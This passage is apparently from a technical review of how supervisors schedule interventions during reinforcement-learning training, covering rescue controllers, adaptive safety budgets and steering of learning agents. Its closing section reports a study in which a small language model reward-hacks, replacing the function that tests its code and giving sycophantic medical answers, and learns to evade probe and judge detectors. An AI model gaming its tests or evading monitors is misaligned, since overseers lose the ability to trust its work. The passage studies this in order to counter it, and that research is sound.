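Most training runs need more than two states and two actions, since the supervisor may, for example, penalise, reset or pause an agent. Meshram and Kaza allow any finite number of states and actions, and the supervisor sees noisy signals instead of the true state. The total level of intervention across all agents must stay within the budget in each round. Replacing this limit with a Lagrange multiplier on each unit of intervention splits the problem into one POMDP per agent.

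The Whittle index usually doesn't apply to this problem. It ranks agents by a single number, which is enough when the supervisor only decides whether to intervene on each one, but with several levels of intervention the supervisor must also choose the level. Proofs of indexability also usually depend on the best policy having a threshold, which is hard to establish when a belief has several dimensions. Meshram and Kaza therefore use approximations, including a greedy rule and simulations of each action followed by a simple policy.

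Meshram, Krishna and Kaza (2026), in *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits*, keep two actions and add a third state. Earlier proofs often needed a low discount factor. They cite a 2025 result by Keqin Liu that covers more than two states but requires a factor below 0.5, at which a reward ten rounds away counts for less than a thousandth of one today. They also note that the two-state guarantee of Mate and colleagues does not extend to factors near 1. The conditions in Meshram, Krishna and Kaza's own proof can hold near 1, provided that the belief after an intervention does not differ too much from the belief without one. A factor near 1 suits a supervisor that cares about the finished agent.

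Their simulations had 50 agents, of which the supervisor could treat ten per step. When all the agents were alike, the index rule clearly outperformed the greedy one. Treating an agent in the middle state slightly reduced its immediate reward but moved it towards the best state. An agent that was always treated spent 94 percent of its time in the best state, while one that was never treated spent 80 percent of its time in the worst. When the agents differed and immediate rewards predicted long-term value well, the two rules performed about equally well. The index rule did better again when the researchers made the best state much more valuable. A supervisor can therefore start with the greedy rule and compute indices only if interventions take several rounds to show their benefit.

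All of these models assume that the agents are independent. That assumption fails if the agents share a network or training data, because correcting one then changes the others.

### Waiting between interventions

An intervention's effect can also take time to show. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026), a supervisor monitors image classifiers already in use, whose accuracy drops when the images change, for instance because they come from a different hospital. The supervisor can request correct labels for recent images at 0.05 cost units each, from a fixed budget. It can also adapt the model slightly (1 unit), roll it back to an earlier version (1.5), retrain it (12), or decline to answer and pass images to a person (0.3 per step).

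Rollback and retraining each have a set waiting period before the supervisor may repeat them. Labels arrive 50 steps late in these experiments, and the supervisor judges the model on a window of past images. A 100-image window therefore still includes images from before a rollback until about 150 steps after it. Suppose the rollback cuts the error rate from 30 to 10 percent. After 100 steps the measured rate is still 20 percent, and a supervisor that trusted it might retrain a model it had already repaired.

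The waiting periods also determine the order of interventions. When the supervisor can no longer show that the error rate is below the limit, it stops answering and rolls back. If the problem remains and the waiting period for rollbacks has not passed, it retrains. If neither is available, it keeps passing images to a person. This fallback has no waiting period, which makes the waiting periods for rollbacks and retraining acceptable. In training, a pause or a strict safeguard could serve as this fallback.

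The supervisor decides whether the model is safe by adding a margin of error to the error rate in a random sample of labels. The margin is wide because it has to remain valid however often the supervisor checks. Under the paper's formula, showing that an observed error rate of 10 percent is truly below 20 percent takes about 880 labels at the first check and more at later ones. A single check planned in advance would need about 150.

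| Policy, on the hospital images | Total cost | Steps above the error limit | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Retrain on a timetable | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Adapt all the time | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Choose actions without the safety check | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Choose actions with the safety check | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

Retraining on a schedule used more units than choosing actions with the safety check and left the model above the limit for longer. The safety check added 5.9 units and removed seven violations, which is less than one unit per violation. However, 880 labels at 0.05 units each come to 44 units, more than the reported total for the whole stream. The total may leave out the labels used for checking, or the experiments may have used a tighter margin than the printed formula gives. The main results also don't show how often the supervisor declined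 to answer, and a supervisor that declines often will have few violations.

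## Should safeguards be loosened or tightened as training goes on?

An untrained agent makes the most mistakes, which is a reason to protect it strictly at first and relax the safeguard as it improves. But strict rules may also keep it from ever earning a reward to learn from, so there is a case for starting leniently and tightening later, as CISR did with its resets on the frozen lake. Researchers have reported good results with both approaches.

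### Widening the region in which the agent acts alone

In their simulations, Daneshmand and colleagues let the agent control the robot only near an upright stance. They measure how far the robot's height and tilt are from that stance, and a rescue controller takes over whenever this distance exceeds a radius $d$. Their schedule widens the radius. At update $u$ of $N$ it is

$$d_u = d_0 + \frac{u-1}{N}\,d_{\max}$$

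so the safeguard is strictest at the start and loosens by the same small amount after every update, whether or not the agent has improved.

They compared this linear schedule with three alternatives on Ant, a four-legged robot, and trained ten agents with each. The logarithmic schedule loosens quickly at first and then more slowly, the step schedule widens the radius in four jumps, and the constant schedule uses the full radius from the start. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

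| Schedule for the radius | Final reward | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2,938 ± 268 | 1,058 ± 934 |
| Logarithmic | 3,055 ± 346 | 1,120 ± 752 |
| Four steps | 1,601 ± 464 | 5,796 ± 2,282 |
| Constant | 305 ± 85 | 30,305 ± 6,863 |

The step schedule led to about 5.5 times as many falls as the linear one. The constant radius led to about 29 times as many falls as the linear schedule and a tenth of the reward, although its agents finished training under much the same safeguard as the others. The linear and logarithmic schedules tied, but with ten agents each and this much variation, the difference in falls has a standard error of about 380, so the experiment could miss a true difference of several hundred. Sudden jumps probably do worse because they put the agent in control of many unfamiliar postures at once.

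Loosening more slowly did not help. When the researchers doubled the length of the run and stretched the linear schedule to fit, the average number of falls on Ant rose from 1,058 to 4,227, and the final reward stayed about the same.

They also held the radius constant at smaller values on Ant, HalfCheetah (a runner that moves in a vertical plane), and Go1 (a model of a commercial four-legged robot). Each cell shows final reward, then falls. The maximum radius for Ant was smaller in this test, so the Ant figures differ from those above.

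| Radius, as a share of the maximum | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% throughout | 3,053 / 1,400 | 990 / 4 | 2,852 / 2,010 |
| 50% throughout | 2,272 / 3,487 | 1,322 / 8,233 | 5,409 / 390 |
| 75% throughout | 3,154 / 5,038 | 724 / 17,854 | 5,558 / 813 |
| 100% throughout | 3,904 / 3,746 | 469 / 25,700 | 5,817 / 1,466 |
| Growing | 3,855 / 15 | 2,698 / 866 | 5,509 / 830 |

On HalfCheetah, the full radius is so wide that the rescuer never acts, so the 100 percent row is effectively training without a safeguard. The growing radius gave about the same reward with 15 falls instead of 3,746. On Ant, the smallest radius almost eliminated falls, but the agents all scored close to 990, which suggests that they learned little beyond staying upright.

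On Go1, keeping the radius at half its maximum throughout training gave almost the same reward as growing it, with fewer than half the falls. The smallest radius was worse on both counts, so a stricter safeguard is not always safer. But finding the best constant radius requires training agents at several settings and accepting their falls. The growing radius did reasonably well on all three robots without that search, although the researchers still chose its maximum by hand for each robot. They did not test a shrinking radius.

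### Learning from steps that the safeguard took

A rescuer that takes over also changes the data the agent learns from. The usual training method makes an action more likely if the episode went well, and it wrongly treats the rescuer's actions as the agent's own. The standard correction, *importance sampling*, multiplies each step by the agent's probability of choosing the action divided by the rescuer's. If movements are continuous and the rescuer always does the same thing in the same state, the rescuer has no probability density to divide by, so the ratio is undefined.

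Daneshmand and colleagues leave out the rescuer's actions but keep their consequences:

$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \mathbb{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{R}]\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\, r(\tau)\Big]$$

$J^{\text{mix}}$ is the average reward of the agent and rescuer together, $\theta$ is the agent's weights, and $r(\tau)$ is the reward of the whole episode. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{R}]$ is 1 while the robot is inside the radius and 0 otherwise. The formula is exact because an episode's probability is a product of one factor for each choice and one for each environment response. The agent's weights affect only the factors for the agent's own choices, so the rescuer's factors drop out of the derivative.

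Suppose the agent acts for 40 steps and leans too far, and the rescuer then takes over for 10 steps but fails to prevent a fall. The update covers only the agent's 40 steps, but the reward it uses includes the penalty for the fall, so movements that lead to such a lean become less likely.

This gradient improves an agent that has a rescuer, but does not train it to act in the states where the rescuer is in control. On Ant, where about 9 percent of rescues end in a fall, agents trained with this correction alone fell about 50,000 times on average, compared with 4,505 times for agents trained with the biased update. The researchers then added a better estimate of the value of states where a rescue begins, and a term that trains the agent to imitate the rescuer, but only in successful rescues. The full method reduced the falls to 866. All of these agents trained under the same widening schedule,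 so the schedule accounts for only part of the result.

Widening the radius also prepares the agent to act alone. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the agent's reward without the rescuer differs from $J^{\text{mix}}$ by at most

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ is the share of time the agent would spend outside the radius if nobody rescued it. By the end of training, the rescuer hardly ever acted on HalfCheetah or Ant, and agents scored the same without it. On Go1 it still acted in about 5 percent of steps, and the agents lost 11 percent of their reward without it. The bound itself is very loose. On Go1 it allows a gap of 6,400 points, and the measured gap was 585.

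### Letting the safety record set the pace

A schedule that counts updates goes on loosening even when the agent is getting worse. In 2022, Sootla and colleagues proposed schedules that respond to the agent's safety record. They move a limit on the cost per episode, the *safety budget*, and the agent can see how much of it remains:

$$z_{t+1} = (z_t - l_t)/\gamma, \qquad z_0 = d$$

Let $z_t$ be the remaining budget, $l_t$ the cost at step $t$, and $d$ the starting budget. Suppose a robot can cross a hazardous area by either of two routes without exceeding the limit. Where the routes meet, a robot that doesn't know how much of its budget it has used may switch from one to the other and exceed the limit.

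The schedule raises the starting budget from a strict value to the target. Sootla and colleagues had noticed that strict budgets led to smaller bursts of cost early in training, and suspected that the agent quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe. They tried two ways of adjusting the budget:

- A *PI controller*, a standard device in engineering, compares the measured cost with a planned value. It changes the budget in proportion to the latest error plus the sum of recent errors.
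- A small learning program chooses whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. It earns 2 points for lowering the budget after costs well above it or raising the budget after costs well below it, and loses a point for moving it the wrong way.

Both methods reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit when an agent learned to swing up a simulated pendulum. The controller did better, but it needed a planned sequence of budgets and switching times. In harder navigation tasks, the researchers raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Agents earned about as much reward as with a constant budget and generally caused less harm during training, but they needed more experience because each agent in effect learns a series of policies. The burst of violations at the start also shrank but never disappeared, because this kind of limit affects only what the agent learns from an action and does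 not block the action.

In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, a trained controller does block the agent. The agent learns to change lanes on a simulated highway, and its cost at each step depends on the gap to the nearest vehicle:

$$c = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{gap}}{1.2 \times \text{speed}}\Big)$$

At 20 metres per second, a gap of 24 metres or more costs nothing and a gap of 18 metres costs 0.25. When the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the controller drives for the rest of the episode. After each stretch of training, the supervisor updates the threshold:

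$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.5\,(r^* - \hat r)$$

within fixed bounds. Here $\hat r$ is the share of recent steps in which the controller drove and $r^*$ is a reference value, for which 0.05 gave the best reward of the four values tested. If the controller drove 15 percent of the time, the threshold falls by 0.05 and the controller takes over sooner. If it drove 1 percent of the time, the threshold rises by 0.02.

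Under this rule, a lower threshold can cause more takeovers, which lower the threshold again, so the safeguard on an agent that starts badly keeps getting stricter until the agent's driving improves enough to reverse the trend. ThriftyDAgger moves its thresholds the other way to keep the number of requests for help steady.

After training in medium traffic, agents with the adaptive threshold crashed in 1 percent of test episodes, and agents with a fixed takeover setting crashed in 6 percent. Their rewards were almost equal (47.3 and 47.0). In replays of recorded traffic from a real highway, the adaptively trained agents crashed in 9 percent of episodes, so the gains in simulation carried over only in part.

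### Tightening what counts as success

Tzannetos and colleagues go in the opposite direction. In their setting, an episode earns a reward only if its total cost stays within a limit $\alpha^*$. An agent that always exceeds the limit earns nothing, however close it comes. Their supervisor therefore trains the agent with a looser limit $\alpha_t$, as close to the target as possible while the agent still earns enough:

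$$\min_{\alpha_t}\; (\alpha_t - \alpha^*)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\alpha_t) \ge \min\{\beta,\, V(\infty)\}$$

$V(\alpha)$ is the agent's average reward under limit $\alpha$, $V(\infty)$ is its average reward with no limit, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ above) was 0.5 in all the experiments. The supervisor can check old episodes against any limit, so it needs no extra test episodes.

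For example, suppose a language model has to solve a problem in at most 20 tokens (pieces of words). In ten attempts, it was right six times, using 60, 75, 80, 95, 120 and 150 tokens. The supervisor sets the limit at 120 because that rewards five of the ten attempts. Once half of the model's attempts are correct within 80 tokens, the supervisor lowers the limit to 80. If the model then gets worse, the supervisor raises the limit again.

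Tzannetos and colleagues prove the advantage of this approach for an agent that walks down a binary tree, turning left or right $H$ times. Costs increase from the leftmost end point to the rightmost, and only the leftmost is within the target limit. An untrained agent turns at random and reaches it once in $2^H$ attempts, which is once in 4,096 when $H$ is 12. The tightening schedule starts with a limit that admits the left half of the end points. Half of the attempts then earn a reward, and all of those began with a left turn, so the agent learns to turn left first. The next limit admits roughly half of the end points that remain, which teaches the second turn, and so on down the tree. The number of attempts this takes is

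$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error allowed at each turn and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With $\epsilon = 2/(H+1)$, the total grows roughly as $H^3$. If $\delta$ is 0.05, it is about 2,750 attempts for 12 turns and 12,400 for 20 turns. With 20 turns, an agent under the target limit would expect to need more than a million attempts for its first reward.

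The guarantee is weak. For 12 turns, this choice of $\epsilon$ allows the agent to go wrong 15 percent of the time at every turn, so it may reach the target in only about 13 percent of attempts, though that is still often enough for ordinary training to take over. The proof also assumes a tree in which all the low-cost paths begin with the same turns. In other tasks, training under a loose limit might reward habits that the agent later has to unlearn.

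In the language-model test, the cost was answer length, and the model earned a reward for a correct answer within the limit. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on short arithmetic word problems.

| Training | Average length (tokens) | Correct | Correct and within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 77% | 0% |
| No limit | 121 | 91% | 0% |
| Target limit throughout | 5 | 61% | 61% |
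| Tightening limit | 3 | 74% | 74% |

The model trained with a tightening limit was 13 points more accurate than the one trained with the target limit, but 17 points less accurate than one trained without a limit. A fixed schedule with exponential decay also worked well when all tasks had the same limit, but less consistently when the limits differed. Its length was based on how long the adaptive schedule had taken, so a supervisor who hadn't run the adaptive schedule first would have to guess.

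A model that uses too many tokens harms no one, and the comparisons score only the finished agent. In two of the other tests, the agent learned to cross a grid without touching lava. With a loose limit, it earns rewards early in training for walking through lava, which would be unacceptable if the lava were real.

### Treating learning as something to steer

Optimal control theory is the mathematics of steering a system over time, and some researchers have applied it to learning itself. Carrasco-Davis, Masís and Saxe (2023), in *Meta-Learning Strategies through Value Maximization in Neural Networks*, define a control signal $g(t)$, which they call effort, and choose it to maximise

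$$V = \int_0^T \gamma^t \big[\eta P(t) - C(g(t))\big]\, dt$$

$P(t)$ is the learner's performance at time $t$, $C$ is the cost of effort, $\eta$ converts performance into the same units as cost, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The method simulates the whole learning period, computes how $V$ would change if the effort at each moment were slightly different, adjusts the effort, and repeats. For a large network, every adjustment would require another full training run, so the paper uses networks simple enough for equations to describe their average learning.

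In their smallest example, one artificial neuron has to tell whether a number $x$ came from a bell curve centred on $\mu$ or one centred on $-\mu$, both with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its output is $x\,w\,(1+g)$, so effort amplifies the learned weight $w$. Averaged over all possible examples, the weight changes according to

$$\tau_w \frac{dw}{dt} = \mu(1+g) - w\big[(\mu^2+\sigma^2)(1+g)^2 + \lambda\big]$$

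where $\tau_w$ sets the speed of learning and $\lambda$ penalises large weights. This equation replaces thousands of random updates with one smooth curve, from which a computer can quickly find the best effort.

The best effort is high at the start and then declines. The learner gives up some reward early to learn faster, then benefits from higher performance for the rest of the period. The best effort is lower for noisier tasks. If $\mu$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0, the neuron can reduce its error from 0.5 to 0.1 when the noise level $\sigma$ is 0.5, but only to 0.4 when $\sigma$ is 2. More effort gets the neuron to its minimum error sooner but cannot lower that minimum. The noise is part of the task, so a supervisor could not remove it by testing more often.

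For a network with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, the averaged equation for the first layer is

$$\tau_w \frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top\big(\Sigma_{xy}^\top - W_2 W_1 \Sigma_x\big) - \lambda W_1$$

and the equation for the second layer has the same form. $\Sigma_{xy}$ describes how inputs and correct answers vary together, $\Sigma_x$ describes how inputs vary together, and the brackets contain what the network has yet to learn. Each layer's change is multiplied by the other layer, so a network with small weights learns slowly at first and then speeds up. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues conclude from several such settings that effort helps most on the easier parts of a task early in learning, followed by sustained effort on the harder parts.

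Finding these schedules usually takes heavy computation, but Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, found an exact formula for one kind of effort, the size of the learning steps. If a learning rate $m$ has a cost of $k m^2$ and the future is not discounted, the best rate is

$$m^*(t) = \sqrt{\frac{P(T) - P(t)}{k}}$$

where $P(T)$ is the performance the learner will reach by the end. If $k$ is 0.1 and the learner will eventually reach 0.9, the best rate is 2 at a performance of 0.5, 1 at a performance of 0.8, and 0 once the learner gets there. During a plateau, the learner should keep its rate constant and wait.

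In image-recognition tests with noisy updates, the formula's schedule was also noisy but beat the best constant rate. The learner has to predict its final performance, and in simulations by Njaradi and colleagues, schedules based on predictions up to 20 percent off still beat the best constant rate. They suggest that a learner could predict this from memories of similar learning periods, much as a supervisor could use records of earlier agents. They also note that most earlier work found its schedules numerically. That includes the 2025 framework of Mignacco and Mori, who use statistical physics to describe the training of a large network with a few summary quantities.

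The case for early effort depends on counting performance throughout training. In the model of Njaradi and colleagues, final performance depends only on the sum of the learning rates over the whole period. If only the finished agent mattered, a constant rate would minimize a quadratic cost for any given sum. CISR scores only the finished agent, so this argument gives its supervisor no reason to concentrate effort at the start. But accidents add up during training, so a supervisor that counts them has a reason to act early.

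These results cannot be applied directly to a real training run. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues need equations for how the agent learns, which nobody has for a walking robot or a large language model, and most of their networks are linear. The formula for the learning rate covers deeper networks, but it assumes very small, noise-free updates and smooth networks, which excludes the widely used ReLU units. Neither objective has a term for accidents. The controls are learning rates and amplifiers, which cannot stop an agent from doing something dangerous.

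### When each direction works

Each schedule changes a different quantity, and they respond differently when the agent does badly.

| Schedule | What it changes | Direction | If the agent does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daneshmand and colleagues | How far from upright the agent stays in control | Looser | Keeps loosening |
| *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning* | The risk at which a trained controller takes over | Looser | Tightens |
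| Sootla and colleagues | The cost allowed per episode | Looser | Tightens |
| Tzannetos and colleagues | The cost at which an episode still earns a reward | Tighter | Loosens |

A rescuer determines what can happen to the agent, and a success limit determines which behaviour earns a reward. In the same run, a supervisor can start with a rescuer that steps in early and a lenient definition of success, then let the agent go further on its own while raising the standard. CISR raised the standard in this way by moving from soft to hard resets, while keeping the barrier in place.

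Sootla and colleagues and Tzannetos and colleagues both schedule a limit on the cost per episode, and their advice seems to conflict because they consider different kinds of task. Sootla and colleagues assume that the agent can solve the task under every limit in their schedule, even the strictest. Tzannetos and colleagues study tasks in which an untrained agent almost never earns a reward under the final limit. A supervisor can find out which case applies by running the untrained agent under the strict limit. If one episode in ten earns a reward, the agent can start with that limit. If none of 300 does, the success rate is probably below 1 percent, and the agent needs a looser limit or an easier task.

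Starting leniently can reduce the total number of violations if nothing blocks the agent's actions. In the tree with 20 turns, an agent under the strict limit would break it about a million times before its first success, because the limit withholds the reward without stopping the agent. An agent with a tightening limit makes about 12,400 attempts before it succeeds regularly. A strict early limit directly protects people and equipment only if a rescuer or barrier enforces it.

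The hardest case is a task in which early mistakes do real damage, nothing can reliably rescue the agent, and a beginner earns no reward under strict limits. No schedule of limits solves this, so the supervisor has to train the agent in simulation first, or start with tasks in which it can do little harm, as Koprulu and colleagues do.

When progress measures are noisy, loosening a barrier requires much more evidence than tightening a success limit, because a mistake can do more harm. Suppose the supervisor tightens a success limit when at least five of the last ten episodes would have met the new one. If the agent's true success rate under the new limit is 40 percent, the supervisor tightens too soon 37 percent of the time. The agent then earns fewer rewards for a while, and the supervisor can restore the old limit. But if the supervisor loosens a rescuer's threshold too soon, the agent may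 fall or crash before the next test.

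## What changes when the agent adapts to the intervention?

An agent in training learns from the supervisor's interventions as well as from its task. If a rescuer always catches the agent, the agent has no reason to avoid falling, and if it loses points when a detector flags it, it has a reason to escape detection. Either problem can make a schedule fail, even when the supervisor's measurements are accurate at the start.

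### Making rescue costly to the agent

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.5 for delivering a parcel by the ramp and 0.8 for using the stairs, where it slips one time in four. If a rescuer catches it every time and the delivery still counts, the stairs give more reward, so the robot learns to take them. Once the supervisor removes the rescuer, the robot falls on one delivery in four. CISR discouraged this reliance on the rescuer by limiting visits to trigger states, which requires a solver for constrained MDPs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) discourages it with an ordinary learning algorithm.

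Their method, SAILR, needs a *backup policy* $\mu$ that is safe from the usual starting positions, such as braking to a halt. It doesn't have to be any good at the task. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the supervisor estimates $\bar Q(s,a)$, the probability of an accident if the agent takes that action and the backup policy then takes over. The supervisor intervenes when

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

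The left side is the action's *advantage*, measured in risk instead of reward. If braking carries a 2 percent risk of a crash and the agent's action carries 10 percent, the difference is 8 percentage points, so the backup policy takes control when the threshold $\eta$ is 5 percent. If the car is already skidding and every action, including braking, carries a 50 percent risk, the difference is zero and the agent keeps control. A rule with a fixed limit on total risk would take over in the skid without reducing the risk, and would prevent the agent from learning about skids.

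The agent then trains on a *surrogate problem*, which is identical to the real task until the supervisor intervenes. When that happens, the agent receives a reward of −1 and its record of the episode ends. In the real environment, the backup policy still steers the robot to safety, but the outcome doesn't affect the agent's reward. In the delivery example, the rule stops the robot as it turns towards the stairs, so choosing the stairs now gives a reward of −1, while the ramp still gives 0.5.

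The best policy for the surrogate problem never triggers an intervention. A forbidden action is worth −1, while an allowed one is worth at least 0 because ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, provided the agent can always find another allowed action afterwards. The advantage rule ensures that it can, because the action with the lowest estimated risk is never riskier than the backup policy.

Under other rules, the agent may learn to accept being stopped. Suppose a corridor gives 1 point per step for ten steps and ends in a spot where the supervisor would stop every possible action. Ignoring discounting, the agent earns 9 points in the corridor after a 1-point penalty for being stopped, compared with 5 on a safe route that gives half as much per step. It therefore learns to walk down the corridor and be stopped at the end.

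Something like this probably happened in one experiment, where a simulated two-legged runner had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. With a simple rule that checked only the predicted height after the next action, the runner never broke the limit in training, but it was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the rule. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the rule left some states without an allowed action. When the risk estimates came from a planner that looked several steps ahead, the agents were safe even after the interventions stopped, and they still had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than standard constrained methods.

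The guarantee for training holds for any agent, however badly it behaves:

$$\text{accident probability} \le \bar Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\eta + \sigma}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\bar Q(d_0,\mu)$ is the backup policy's estimated risk from the starting positions, $\sigma$ allows for errors in the risk estimates, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later accidents count for less. When the agent runs without the supervisor after training, the bound grows by $\varepsilon$, the amount by which the agent's total reward falls short of the best possible in the surrogate problem.

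The bound on accident risk is useful only if the threshold, the error in the risk estimates and the finished agent's shortfall in total reward are all very small. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a backup risk of 1 percent and a threshold of 0.0001, the bound is 2 percent, but a threshold of 0.01 would push it above 100 percent. An error of 0.0001 in the risk estimates can add another 2 percentage points. Total reward can reach 100 in this case, and a shortfall of just 0.01 adds a full point. Raising the penalty for being stopped from 1 to 10 reduces that to a tenth of a point, though it may also make the problem harder to learn.

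This safety lowers the agent's performance when the best way to do the task is one the supervisor would stop. If the best policy would trigger the rule in 1 percent of episodes, the agent can score as much as 2 points out of 100, plus $\varepsilon$, below that policy.

A supervisor can't observe $\varepsilon$, but it can count how often the rule still acts. As with CISR's safeguards, removing the rule can add accidents only in episodes where it would have acted. If the rule hasn't acted in 300 recent episodes and the agent is no longer changing, the added risk per episode is probably below 1 percent. The supervisor can therefore use the agent's own record to decide when to remove the rule, without a timetable learned from other agents.

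### Steering agents whose learning rule is unknown

SAILR works with any learning algorithm that eventually solves the surrogate problem. A supervisor with a limited number of training blocks also needs to know how fast the agent will respond, but may not know this. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies a supervisor that adds to the rewards of several learning agents to move them towards a target behaviour.

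Their main example is the Stag Hunt, a two-player game. If both hunt, each earns 5, and if both gather, each earns 2. A player who hunts alone earns nothing, while the other earns 4 from gathering. If the other player hunts with probability $q$, hunting earns $5q$ on average and gathering earns $2 + 2q$, so hunting is better only when $q$ is above two thirds. Two players who start below that level usually drift towards gathering, although both would be better off if both hunted. A bonus of slightly more than $2 - 3q$ for hunting reverses the drift. This threshold is 1 point at $q = 1/3$ and half a point at $q = 1/2$, and above two thirds the players need no bonus.

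The supervisor chooses a strategy $\psi$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \mathbb{E}_{\psi,f}\Big[\beta\, G(\pi_{T+1}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} c(\pi_t, u_t)\Big]$$

$G$ measures how close the agents' final policy $\pi_{T+1}$ is to the target, and $c$ is the amount the agents collect from the payments $u_t$ in round $t$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the supervisor will pay for a better result. The supervisor doesn't know which learning rule the agents follow, so it averages over a list $F$ of possible rules. It assumes that each update depends only on the agents' current policy and the rewards they now face.

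The supervisor gets one run with the real agents and cannot reset them. It can practise on a simulator of every learning rule on the list, but during the real run its only evidence about the agents is how they have responded so far. Agents with the same current policy can need different payments depending on that history. If they have barely moved after several payments, they are probably slow learners and need more, whereas if they reached that policy quickly, they may need little more. The best strategy therefore depends on the whole history, or on a belief about the learning rule that summarises it. This is again a POMDP, with the learning rule as the hidden part of the state.

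In one test, the agents' learning speed varied from update to update around an average of either 0.7 or 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the supervisor starts with even odds and infers a speed of 0.9 from one update, the probability it assigns to the faster type rises only to 0.54. Ten updates that average 0.9 raise it to 0.84. Huang and colleagues compared a strategy that tracks this probability with strategies built for one type. Each cell shows how often the agents ended very close to the target, followed by the total paid.

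| Strategy | Slow learners | Fast learners |
|---|---|---|
| Built for slow learners | 99% / 10.6 | 100% / 8.2 |
| Built for fast learners | 13% / 7.6 | 100% / 5.6 |
| Updates a belief | 87% / 10.5 | 99% / 6.1 |

The strategy designed for fast learners almost always failed with slow ones, and the strategy designed for slow learners spent nearly 50% more than necessary on fast ones. The belief-based strategy avoided most of the failures and most of the extra spending, but it still missed the target with slow learners about one time in eight.

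Agents can also respond to payments in ways that make the supervisor pay more. In another test, ten agents each belonged to one of three types. Two types learned more slowly once payments passed a threshold, which kept the payments coming for longer, and the third always learned at the same speed. There were 59,049 possible combinations of types, too many to track the probability of each, so Huang and colleagues spent the first 30 of 500 rounds identifying the types and the rest steering the agents. Payments below the thresholds could not distinguish the types, because all three responded the same way. A strategy trained to tell the types apart identified them almost perfectly in those 30 rounds, while random payments took more than 300.

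The main weakness is that the supervisor needs a list of learning rules that includes the agent's true one, and a simulator for each rule. Nobody has such a list for a large language model.

Instead of listing possible behaviours, *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) assumes that over any stretch of rounds, each agent does nearly as well as it would have done with the best single policy for that stretch. A mean-field game (MFG) models a very large population in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of the rest. The supervisor doesn't know how the environment works or what the agents earn, so it has to pay them to explore. With a standard learning rule, the population's total distance from the best outcome grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the average distance takes a run about sixteen times as long.

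The supervisor has to keep paying agents whose own rewards pull them away from the target, or they will drift back, but the average payment shrinks to zero if agents have no rewards of their own. Suppose the target behaviour earns an agent 0.4 per round and another behaviour earns 0.9. As a benchmark, Widmer and colleagues use payments that raise the reward for every behaviour to the same maximum, say 1. This costs 0.6 per round at the target for as long as the supervisor wants agents to stay there. Paying 0.5 for the target behaviour alone would also remove the incentive to switch, and Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper schemes may exist.

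A temporary intervention is therefore enough when the agent would stay at the target by itself, as in the Stag Hunt. If the intervention works against the agent's reward, the supervisor has to keep it in place or change the reward.

### Penalties from an imperfect detector

Language models in training can often earn a high reward without doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*. A common response is to penalize the model during training whenever a detector finds a hack. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters. They built three training environments, each with a loophole, and ran every condition with ten random seeds.

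In the coding environment, the model can replace the function that tests its program, so a wrong answer passes. In the medical environment, it earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the third, it writes short biographies and earns more for detail than for accuracy, which rewards invented facts. Most experiments used the coding environment, where a run counted as reward hacking if hacked answers outnumbered correct ones or the answers became useless.

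The researchers used two kinds of detector. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a *judge* is a larger language model that reads the finished answer. With the standard penalty, most runs with either detector ended in reward hacking, and the models had learned to avoid detection.

To separate the effects of accuracy and this adaptation, Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by taking correct verdicts and flipping a random share of them. The model cannot learn to exploit such errors because they follow no pattern. Simulated detectors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy did as well as or better than real ones of the same or higher accuracy, both at preventing hacks and at preserving the model's skill.

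A 90 percent accurate detector works because it makes the average reward for hacking lower than for an honest attempt. The model earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and the penalty is 3 points. A hack is caught nine times in ten, so it averages 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. When hacking starts to spread, an honest attempt succeeds about 35 percent of the time, so it averages 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 points before penalties. The detector wrongly penalises one honest attempt in ten, which lowers the average by 0.3 to 1.25. (The paper describes these false alarms as affecting only correct attempts, which would give about 1.45, but its figure of 1.25 matches a penalty on one in ten of all honest attempts.) Both figures are higher than the 0.8 for a hack.

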